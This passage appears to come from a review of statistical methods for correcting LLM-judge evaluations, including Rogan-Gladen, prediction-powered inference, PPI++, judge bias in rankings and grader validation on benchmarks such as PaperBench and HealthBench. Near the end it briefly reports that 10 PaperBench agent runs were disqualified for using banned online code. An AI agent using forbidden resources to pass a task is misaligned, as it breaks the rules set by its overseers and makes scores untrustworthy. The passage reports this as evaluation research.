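The correction needs estimates of a and r, which have errors of their own. Suppose people label 300 randomly chosen answers and find 200 good and 100 bad. The judge accepts 190 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones, and it also passes 70% of 3,000 answers that nobody has labelled. The approximate variance of the corrected score is

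Var(g) = [ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − g)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + g² × r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / J²

N is the number of unlabelled answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good answers. The 95% margin is ±4.9 percentage points. If the researchers knew a and r exactly, it would be ±2.2. Running the judge on a million more answers would only reduce the margin from ±4.9 to ±4.4, because the other two terms depend on the human labels.

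The raw score of 70% has a much narrower margin, ±1.6 points, but that range excludes the true value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Significance tests on raw scores have the same problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports that they produce too many false positives, and that with many agreement measures for numeric scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". One likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

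Dividing by J also magnifies every error, which makes the correction useless as the judge approaches guessing. If a judge accepts 55% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, J is 0.05. A pass rate of 53% then gives a corrected score of 60%, 54% gives 80%, and 56% gives an impossible 120%. When J is 0, good and bad answers pass equally often, so the pass rate can't be used to estimate how many are good.

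### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate the two error rates separately. It works in three steps:

1. Average the judge's scores over the large set of unlabelled answers.
2. On the labelled sample, subtract the judge's score from the human score for each answer and average the differences.
3. Add this average difference to the average from step 1.

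In the example, the judge's average is 70%. Among the 300 labelled answers, people passed 10 that the judge failed and failed 20 that it passed, so the average difference is (10 − 20) / 300 = −3.3%. Adding this to the judge's average again gives an estimate of 66.7%.

With h for the human score and s for the judge's score, the variance is

Var = Var(s)/N + Var(h − s)/n

Here n is the number of labelled answers. The judge's scores have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the differences have a variance of 30/300 − 0.033² = 0.099. Dividing each variance by its sample size and adding the results gives 0.21/3,000 + 0.099/300 = 0.00040, which corresponds to a margin of ±3.9 points. Using the 300 human labels alone would give ±5.3 points. The corrected margin is smaller because most of the differences are zero, so they vary less than the human scores do.

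If the judge is poor, the differences can vary more than the human scores, and the method does worse than the labels alone. A later version, PPI++, fixes this with a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the estimate the lowest variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction fits the same formula with λ = 1/J. All the methods agree in the example because the judge passed 70% of both the labelled and the unlabelled answers. The last column below shows the results if it had passed 73% of the unlabelled answers.

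| Method | λ | 95% margin | Estimate at 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±5.3 | 66.7% |
| PPI++ | 0.72 | ±3.6 | 68.8% |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | ±3.9 | 69.7% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.33 | ±4.9 | 70.7% |

The methods treat the extra three points differently. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the same answers, much of the gap is due to chance, and PPI++ reduces it to account for this. Rogan-Gladen enlarges the gap because it assumes that the difference in quality is real and that the judge's errors have shrunk it.

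For random samples, PPI++ is therefore the better choice. Fiedler reports that another 2026 comparison, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen, especially with weak judges. As J approaches 0, the best λ does too, so the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone instead of diverging.

Lee and colleagues compared using human labels directly with using the same number of labels to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to unlimited judged answers. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to beat the labels alone. The correction did not beat them for any of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, although it came close with Claude Opus 4.6. It did beat them with GPT-4.1-mini on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark. But Rogan-Gladen does not use the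 share of good answers in the labelled sample. PPI++ does, and in theory it is never worse than the labels alone.

The weight λ is estimated, and the estimate can be poor when there are few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* therefore shrinks λ when the labels leave it uncertain, and its software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 labels.

### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

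With few labels, an unbiased estimate can be too noisy to be useful, as Unell and colleagues also argue. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, looks for the values of g, a and r that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable:

| Observation | Probability |
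|---|---|
| Labelled good, judge passes it | g(1 − r) |
| Labelled good, judge fails it | gr |
| Labelled bad, judge passes it | (1 − g)a |
| Labelled bad, judge fails it | (1 − g)(1 − a) |
| No label, judge passes it | g(1 − r) + (1 − g)a |
| No label, judge fails it | 1 minus the line above |

The method multiplies these probabilities over all the answers and searches for the maximum, keeping a and r within limits set by the labelled sample. For each error rate, it starts by treating all values as equally likely, updates on the labels and keeps the central 75% of the resulting distribution. If the judge passed two of ten bad answers, the method restricts its estimate of the false-accept rate to between about 12% and 40%. The range narrows with more labels.

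A 75% range misses the true rate about one time in four. With two error rates, at least one range will miss roughly 44% of the time if the misses are independent. A true rate just outside its range does little harm, but "boundedly bad" is an odd description of a judge when the bounds fail this often. The bounds are better understood as a way to keep a few unlucky labels from producing an extreme estimate.

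Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. Because this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction has the same effect as adding about 10% more labels. A version that groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group lowers the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to around 43% more labels. Splitting the data therefore seems to matter more than the limits do. The gains are largest when labels are scarce.

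### Why the savings are limited

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how many human labels a judge can save under the best possible correction. With unlimited judged answers, PPI++ makes n labels as useful as

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.595, so 300 labels could be worth up to 741. (With 3,000 judged answers, they are worth about 650.) Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if labels and verdicts are both pass or fail, people label a random sample, and the method uses nothing about an answer except its label and verdict.

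Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The judge must agree with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. A team that needed 1,000 labels without a judge would still need at least 500, however many answers the judge scored.

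For example, suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers are good, and the judge is also right on 900 of them. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones. Every answer it passes is then good, but so are half of the 200 it rejects, so its verdict is no better than a coin flip on the group that contains all the model's mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. A judge that passed all 1,000 answers would also be right on 900, but it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

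The general argument turns each verdict into a probability x that the answer is good, such as 0.5 for the rejected answers above. Someone who predicts "good" with probability x is wrong 2x(1 − x) of the time, while the squared error of x as a forecast averages x(1 − x), which is half as much. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, these random predictions do too. Write b for the share of good answers. The average squared error is then at least (1 − b)/2. The labels have a variance of b(1 − b), so the share of that variance the judge leaves unexplained is at least

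[(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b)

Since b can't exceed 1, this is always at least one half. It also gives a slightly tighter limit, because each label can be worth at most 2b, or 1.8 in the example, where the model is right 90% of the time.

The limit can be much lower when models make the same mistakes. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the judge marks the model's answers by comparing them with its own, and the model is right whenever the judge is right. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge has chosen the same wrong answer and marks it as correct. Dorner and colleagues show that each human label is then worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge.

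On MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible gain from correcting judged scores with human labels stayed below a factor of two, except when the strongest models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The gain was larger when the judge reported a probability instead of a plain verdict, and it slightly exceeded two for a model only 5% less accurate than the judge.

### When a judge can save more

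The theorem compares how often the judge agrees with the labels to how often the model is right, so their relative strength as models matters only indirectly. If marking is easier than answering, as when the judge has an answer key, a weak judge can agree with the labels far more often than the model is right. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to these cases. If the judge makes at least half as many mistakes as the model, each label can be worth up to four, and if it makes at least a tenth as many, up to 20. The actual value can be well below the limit. In the running example, the judge makes 30% as many mistakes as the model, which gives a limit of 6.7, but each label can be worth at most 2.5.

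The condition can hold even when the judge is very accurate. If 99% of a model's replies are acceptable and the judge is right about 98% of them, each human label combined with the judge's scores is worth at most two human labels alone. The theorem is therefore most restrictive for benchmarks on which models already do very well.

Gains above a factor of two were rare even when Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects. They occurred in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama 3.1 405B did. Splitting the questions might have helped because a judge that is weaker overall can be stronger on some subjects.

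As a rule of thumb, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends using a judge when ρ² is at least 0.4 and dropping it when ρ² is below 0.2. By the formula above, each human label is worth 1.67 labels at the first threshold and 1.25 at the second. Judges can therefore be useful for strong models despite the theorem, because a judge well within its limit can save 40% of a large labelling budget.

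### Borrowed labels

Reusing old labels saves money, but prediction-powered inference gives the wrong result if the share of good answers in the old set differs from that in the new one. Suppose the judge's error rates are the same as before, but half of the labelled answers are good instead of two thirds. The average human-minus-judge difference is then 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.20 = −0.075, and the estimate is 62.5% instead of 66.7%. PPI++ is further off, at about 59%, because it gives the labelled sample more weight. Rogan-Gladen still gives 66.7%, since it takes only the judge's error rates from the labels. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and their argument is strong for reused labels.

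But the judge's error rates must also be the same on the new set, and they may not be. If the old set has easier questions, the judge probably made fewer mistakes on it. Error rates can also differ between the models being compared. Suppose a second model is also right 66.7% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing and the judge accepts 40% of them. The judge passes 76.7% of its answers, compared with 70% for the first model. Correcting both scores with the first model's error rates gives 66.7% for the first model and 75.6% for the second. The correction widens the false gap from 6.7 points to 8.9 because it divides the gap by J, which is less than 1.

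Fiedler found a severe case on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma trailed by 12.7 points in the raw scores. After Rogan-Gladen correction with one set of labels shared by both models, it trailed by 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. With separate labels for each model, the Rogan-Gladen interval no longer excluded zero, but it ran from −64 to +53 points.

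PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. Fiedler attributes this large gap to the poor judge. That seems doubtful, since PPI++ gives a poor judge little weight, and a different judge led to almost the same estimate (13.7). A labelled sample on which Gemma happened to do unusually well would explain both estimates.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference between models, and the interval for that difference. This check can rule out sharing labels between models, but it can't show that sharing is safe. On the mathematics questions, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied. Labelling a random sample of each model's answers costs more, but it avoids assuming that models can share labels.

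### Correcting for length without labels

The length-adjusted scoring described earlier needs no human labels. But Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that pairwise verdicts alone can't separate length bias from quality if each answer has its own unknown quality. Their model is

log-odds that A beats B = (q_A − q_B) + c(x_A − x_B) + position effect

where q is quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's bias. Suppose c is 1. Now set c to 0 and raise the quality of every elaborate answer by 1. Every predicted verdict stays the same, so no verdict can show which version is true. In tests with real judges, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c. The position effect doesn't have this problem, because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

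The software still prints an estimate of c because the fitting procedure assumes that quality and length are unrelated. The correction works when that assumption is true. In sets of 30 answers built so that elaboration added nothing, it raised the share of the five best answers that five cheap judges identified, with gains of 20 to 32 percentage points. On SummEval, where longer summaries tend to have higher human ratings, the correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

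Length-adjusted scoring can estimate the effect because it gives each model a single quality, but it rests on a similar assumption.

Xu and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is to write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and have the judge compare them. Both versions have the same quality if the elaboration adds nothing, so c can be estimated from the verdicts. The other is to use a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials, but the trials came from only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of harmful approvals could be as high as 6% of sets. Even with 40 labels, only 59% of the corrections that would have helped passed the check.

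### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Every correction based on human labels moves the score towards the one those raters would have given. Suppose the raters in the running example are careless and pass one bad answer in five, along with every good answer. They would pass 66.7% + 0.2 × 33.3% = 73.3% of the answers. If the labelled sample is random, both Rogan-Gladen and prediction-powered inference will return about 73.3%, which is further from the true 66.7% than the uncorrected score of 70%.

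If the human labels are flawed, collecting more of the same kind only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. For example, correcting a judge with the SummEval crowdworkers' ratings would accurately estimate those ratings, but they hardly distinguish one system from another. None of the statistics in this section can detect this problem, because they all treat the human label as the truth. Detecting it requires a second set of labels from better-informed raters, or answers whose quality is already known.

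## How judge error changes a benchmark's results

People usually read a benchmark to find out which system is better. A judge that makes many mistakes can still rank the systems correctly, as long as it makes them at the same rates on every system's answers.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

Suppose two systems each give 60% good answers, and the judge accepts 95% of the good answers and 20% of the bad answers from both. Each system then scores 0.95 × 60% + 0.20 × 40% = 65%. Both scores are five points too high, but the systems are still correctly tied.

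Now suppose the second system's wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge accepts 30% of them but only 10% of the first system's. The first system then scores 57% + 4% = 61% and the second scores 57% + 12% = 69%. The judge's errors cause the whole eight-point gap. The first system would need about 69% good answers, nine points more than the second, to get the same score.

This judge grades 89% of the answers correctly. A judge that accepted 80% of the good answers and 25% of the bad ones from both systems would grade only 78% correctly, but it would score both systems at 58% and correctly show a tie. Adding questions doesn't remove the first judge's false gap. With 100 questions per system, the gap has a margin of error of ±13 points, so a careful reader would ignore it, but with 1,000 questions the margin shrinks to ±4 points and the gap looks real.

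*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that human assessors ranked certain "oracle" reference search systems above every system that used a language model to order the documents. LLM judges instead put all the language-model systems on top. The extreme case is a system that uses the judge itself as a component. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates this with BM25, an old keyword-search method. If evaluators defined the relevant documents as BM25's own top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score.

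### An experiment that changed its judge's error rate

An experiment's treatment can affect the judge's errors as well as the behaviour under study. A June 2026 preprint reported that the hallucination rate of AI agents working in a team rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when each agent could read everything its teammates wrote, and called this contamination. Rodrigues (2026) has since withdrawn the claim in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*.

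In the experiment, three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. The judge received six correct facts and one agent's message, and flagged every fact that the message contradicted. If the planner wrote that the booking record had the wrong city, the judge could count this correct report as a hallucination. Agents can only report a teammate's mistake if they see it, so sharing messages would raise the hallucination score even if nobody believed the mistake.

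The June runs saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody can rescore them. Rodrigues instead took 1,832 messages from a later version of the experiment and had three judges from different companies label each fact. The labels separated wrong values that an agent asserted from those it only attributed to someone else. These are the results for the trips planned by Claude Haiku agents:

| Measure | No messages shared | All messages shared | Difference |
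|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge's rate | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Wrong value only attributed | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |

Of the 50 messages in which the planner or the advisor had been exposed to the wrong city, 49 attributed the city to another source and none stated it as fact.

The problem was the question the judge was asked, which didn't match the claim about hallucination. When Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value, as the original prompt did, the three new judges also showed an increase of about 0.20, so a stronger judge would not have prevented the problem.

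No person has checked the new labels, and only ten trials had full sharing. With Llama agents, two of 40 exposed messages asserted the wrong city. In later trials with two Claude judges, sharing lowered the asserted rate by 0.051 if both judges had to agree and raised it by 0.016 if either was enough. These results are enough to reject the original reading of the +0.265, but not to show that sharing never spreads errors.

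### Good verdicts and good rankings

How well a judge ranks systems depends on whether its mistakes favour particular systems, so it may rank them badly even if it is right about most single answers, or well even if it is often wrong.

*Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges* (2024; not Soumik's study of the same name) found that a script that checks whether a response contains the reference answer ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, although the script agreed with people much less often.

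Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested this on a larger scale in *JuStRank*. They had 48 judges score the answers of 63 systems to 500 questions. Forty of the judges were ten language models with four prompt formats each, and the other eight were reward models. The researchers ranked the systems by each judge's scores and compared each ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, which means it ordered roughly nine in ten pairs of systems as the voters did. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. Judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests single verdicts, were not always better at ranking systems.

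One of two traits that help explain the difference is what Gera and colleagues call decisiveness. Where people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This exaggeration gives a poor estimate of the win rate, but it makes the better system easier to identify from few answers. More decisive judges tended to rank systems more accurately (a correlation of 0.55).

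The other trait is bias towards particular systems, and judges with more of it ranked systems less accurately (−0.56). Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often placing it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

A high tau is easier to reach when the systems range from very weak to very strong. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) objects that researchers usually validate judges in a setting quite unlike model development, and tests them on pairs of systems closer in ability. Another weakness of the JuStRank comparison is that the votes and the judges' scores came from different sets of questions. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends measuring agreement on individual labels alongside the rank correlation, partly because a judge that ranks today's systems well may hinder the development of a new kind of system.

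### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim's preregistered study avoids the mismatch in questions, because its judges and voters saw the same answers. They had five judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems, in 33 pairings, with the answers shown in both orders. They predicted that agreement on single battles would be low (a median kappa below 0.6) but that the rankings would still match (a median tau above 0.8). Agreement was low, as predicted, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67.

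| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs of systems in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas slightly understate how well the judges did. Han and Kim recorded a tie whenever a judge's two verdicts conflicted, and because they kept only battles in which the voter picked a winner, every tie counts as a disagreement. If votes for the left and right answers were equally common, Flash-Lite matched the voter in about 70% of the battles it decided and Luna in about 54%, hardly better than guessing.

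Luna's ranking is so poor because its errors favored Anthropic's Claude models, three of which the voters put in the last three places. When Anthropic's models faced other companies' systems, Luna scored them 0.245 higher than the voters did, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a tie 0.5.

Haiku and Flash-Lite also made systematic errors, but in the other direction. They scored Anthropic's systems about 0.1 too low and Google's and OpenAI's 0.1 to 0.16 too high. The four systems that voters ranked highest all came from Google and OpenAI, so these errors mostly exaggerate the differences in the human ranking, much as decisive judges do in JuStRank. Part of the tau of 0.89 may therefore come from biases that happened to agree with the human ranking of these nine systems, and the same judges might do worse on another nine.

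The two expensive Claude judges agreed with the voters less than Haiku and Flash-Lite did. They may still judge correctness just as well, since a stronger model may give more weight to accuracy than a casual voter does.

### What a second provider's judge adds

People who lack human labels often repeat a comparison with another company's judge and trust the result if both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this precaution with their three cheap judges on the 23 pairs of systems where human raters had a statistically clear preference. They counted a judge as reaching a conclusion on a pair only if its preference was also statistically clear.

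| Judge or judges | Conclusions reached, of 23 | Matching the human winner |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

When two judges reached the same conclusion, it was right 90% of the time on average, compared with 80% for a single judge. All of that gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite did not improve accuracy, because each had only one wrong conclusion and it was the same one. Any pairing with Luna left 15 of the 23 comparisons undecided.

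When two judges agree, researchers need human labels to tell these cases apart. Frequent disagreement suggests that one of the judges is unsuitable, so a second judge is more useful for detecting a problem than for confirming that the first judge is suitable.

More verdicts from the same judge would not have corrected the bad comparisons. Haiku and Flash-Lite settled on the human winner with only 25 verdicts in 22 of the 23 pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more in eight pairs. But even with up to 100 verdicts, Sonnet failed to settle on the human winner in six pairs, Opus in eight and Luna in 16. The money would be better spent on a small set of human labels that shows which judge suits the task.

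The study is small, and its main result on replication depends on one bad judge, Luna, which may have done so badly because it ran with its reasoning switched off. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing the results of three others, though they give a logistical reason. The human ranking is uncertain too, because each pair had only about 120 votes, which leaves a margin of error of roughly ±9 points on its win rate. With nine systems, every judge's tau was within the range that random errors could produce, so the taus alone can't show that a judge is biased. The evidence for bias is the consistent preference for or against particular providers.

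### Replacing the judge

A benchmark that relies on a commercial judge will eventually have to replace it, because providers retire old models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit from July 2026, tested whether newer or larger judges are better, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of labelled answers.

Of 18 comparisons between judge models of neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next one up. On PandaLM, a broad set of paired answers, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 76.9% of the time and the 1.7-billion-parameter model 77.9%. No judge was best on all four sets.

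The audit measured the judges' accuracy, but two equally accurate judges can give the same model different benchmark scores. Suppose half of a model's answers are good. A judge that accepts all the good answers and 40% of the bad ones is right 80% of the time and gives the model a score of 70%. A judge that accepts 60% of the good answers and none of the bad ones is also right 80% of the time, but gives a score of 30%.

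*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured the effect of judge error on a real benchmark, Arena-Hard v2.0. The experiment kept GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers to 500 prompts fixed and changed only the judging. An outcome is a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini on one prompt, and the score runs from 0 to 100.

| Change from the default setup (GPT-4.1 as judge) | Size of the change in score | Outcomes changed |
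|---|---|---|
| None, just a second run | About 1 point | 21.2% |
| Criteria that put accuracy first | 0.5 points | 26.9% |
| Verdict only, with no reasoning and fewer instructions | 4.1 points | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 0.2 points | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge | 4.0 points | 35.0% |

The second run barely changed the score because shifts in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the outcome shifted towards GPT-4.1 mini on 56 prompts and away from it on 49. Most of these outcomes had been close. A rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties, but only about 5% of those with a wide margin.

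Switching the judge to Gemini changed more than a third of the outcomes but barely changed the score. Anyone using the individual verdicts, for instance as training data, would have received quite different labels. The other replacement, Claude, lowered the score by four points. Gemini's small effect on the score may have been luck, since Yorke tested only one pair of systems and ran Gemini and Claude only once, in a separate session.

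A four-point difference in score can change a model's leaderboard rank substantially. Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models with published results, and three identical runs of the default setup ranked it 11th, 7th and 11th. Several models ranked near it scored within about two points of it. Arena-Hard's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative, so anyone publishing a score also needs to name the judge.

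Results may be less stable where quality is more a matter of taste. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that changing the judge often reordered the models. The judges' rankings typically correlated at 0.35 or less with those of human panels.

### Are judged rankings mostly noise?

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that an LLM-judged benchmark without tightly defined objectives can produce rankings that look certain but are largely noise. They use Arena-Hard Auto as their case.

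One test measures how much of a judge's overall verdict follows from the evaluation criteria it is supposed to apply. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criteria explained less than 10% of the variation in the overall verdict. Another test checks whether the criteria measure different things. Most had correlations above 0.93 with each other, so scoring them separately added very little information.

They also object to how the benchmark combines verdicts. It uses a method like Elo, the chess rating system, which gives each player one number based on wins and losses. If a judge prefers model A to B, B to C and C to A, each by the same margin, all three get the same rating, and the ratings don't show that the verdicts contradict each other.

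These results are worrying, but they could have other explanations. A good judge might weigh the criteria differently for coding questions than for writing questions, which would leave some of its overall verdict unexplained. The criteria could also be correlated because strong models do better on all of them.

The problem seems to be only partly noise. The order of closely matched models is noisy, as the jump from 11th to 7th shows. But Yorke's reruns of a later version of the benchmark moved the score by only about a point, and a score made of noise wouldn't repeat so well. The rest of the problem is one of validity more than reliability, because the score is stable but nobody can say which qualities it reflects.

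### How benchmarks in use check their graders

Several newer benchmarks replace the overall impression with a rubric and publish a check of the judge, which they usually call a grader.

OpenAI's HealthBench originally used GPT-4.1 to grade medical conversations against a list of criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical models, used Gemma-4-31B instead and tested it on 29,511 physician-labeled judgments from OpenAI. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts the benchmark for Japan and checks nine grader setups against physicians on 77 cases.

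*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) had AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and scored their attempts on 8,316 criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. *MKA* (2026) tests agents on professional tasks from start to finish.

| Benchmark | Grader | Measure | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
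|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Gemma-4-31B | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| JHealthBench-L | Qwen3.8-27B | Balanced F1 | 0.851 | 0.756 |
| PaperBench | o3-mini | F1 | 0.83 | – |
| GDPval | A specially trained model | Raw agreement | 66% | 71% |
| MKA | An agent-based grader | Raw agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |

F1 combines the fraction of a grader's "met" labels that are correct with the fraction of met items that the grader labels "met". A perfect grader scores 1. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so that the more common label doesn't dominate.

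The figures depend heavily on what the graders decide. MKA's criteria are factual, such as whether a computed value is within a tolerance. All three experts gave the same verdict on 99.7% of them, so almost every disagreement between the experts and the grader must be the grader's error. GDPval's graders decide which of two pieces of work is better, and experts often disagree about this.

Patwardhan and colleagues describe their automated grader's 66% agreement with human experts as only five points below the experts' agreement with each other. If chance agreement is about 50%, though, the grader is 16 points above chance and the experts are 21 points above it. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts to grade GDPval, and they don't provide automated results for every task.

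#### Changes of grader on HealthBench

Gemma scored the model gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher on HealthBench than OpenAI had with GPT-4.1, even though Gemma looks like a good replacement for GPT-4.1 by the figures in the table. On a harder subset, where OpenAI's figure was 22.8%, Gemma's score was 11.6 points higher. Some of the difference may come from the answers themselves, if each team generated its own. *MeditronFO* compares models only under a single grader and doesn't compare its scores with published ones, which seems the right policy.

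Changing the grader doesn't always change the result of a comparison. *Health-SCORE* (2026) tested a way of improving health answers and ran the evaluation with GPT-4.1 as the grader, then with o3. The score for awareness of context rose from 0.225 to 0.497 with GPT-4.1 and from 0.223 to 0.491 with o3. Both graders come from OpenAI, so a grader from another company would have been a harder test.

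*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used graders from three model families. Each grader scored original answers and versions with planted false statements, and the study compared which version in each pair the graders scored higher. All three graders agreed on only about 38% of the pairs, exactly two agreed on 53.6%, and all three differed on 8.8%. The recommended grader has also changed with the benchmark, and HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, uses GPT-5.4.

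On the Japanese version, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 had nearly the same F1 as graders (0.851 and 0.850), but their average errors on a whole case were 0.144 and 0.187. One likely reason is that mistakes within a case can cancel or add up, depending on their direction. With only 77 cases, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

#### From validation set to benchmark

PaperBench shows how hard it is to apply error rates measured on a validation set to the benchmark itself. Grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours, while using the o3-mini judge costs about $66. To check the judge, Starace and colleagues hand-graded partial replications of five papers, some built from scratch and some adapted from the original code. The judge was right on 83% of the criteria.

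If the judge accepted 17% of unmet criteria everywhere, an agent that achieved nothing would score about 17%. The weakest agent in the main experiment scored 2.6%, so the judge must have accepted a far smaller share of its unmet criteria. One reason is that a submission without the required script automatically gets zero on two of the three types of criteria, so low scores are more reliable than the 83% suggests. But the validation set does not establish the judge's error rate for an agent that submits plausible, complete-looking work.

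### Faults that a perfect judge would leave in place

A benchmark can mislead even if every verdict is correct. In the review described earlier, Bean and colleagues found evidence of validity for only about half of the 445 benchmarks.

One common fault is an unrepresentative set of tasks. GDPval covers work that people can do alone on a computer, with all the instructions given at the start. It excludes tasks that need conversation with colleagues, proprietary software or much unwritten knowledge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks. These tasks take an expert a median of 4.0 hours and come with a median of six source files, compared with 2.3 hours and one file for GDPval. A model's win rate on the original tasks may not hold for the new ones.

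Even within one occupation, AI scores can depend on the form of the task. *ORQA* (2026), a set of professional knowledge questions, shares nine occupations with GDPval. In GDPval, models matched or beat professionals relatively often on lawyers' tasks (at least 50%) and rarely on nurse practitioners' (under 25%). On ORQA, the order reverses, with 42.2% of questions right for lawyers and 82.8% for nurse practitioners. *ORQA* suggests that its legal questions require finding one specific provision, while GDPval rewards long written work. Better grading of either benchmark wouldn't settle which occupation AI handles better.

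Leaked answers can also distort a benchmark's scores. The original code for almost all of PaperBench's papers is online. The rules ban agents from using it, and 10 of 646 runs were disqualified after a program searched the agents' logs for banned addresses. Even a perfect judge would have passed the copied code, because it works. The log search can't detect code that a model memorised in training. Starace and colleagues thought memorisation was unlikely for the models of early 2025 because the papers were recent, but the papers come from a 2024 conference, so this argument is weaker for newer models.

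The software around a model can change the ranking too. With PaperBench's standard setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. With a setup that stopped agents from finishing early, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude 16.1%. The same judge graded both experiments, and each ranking may be accurate for its setup.

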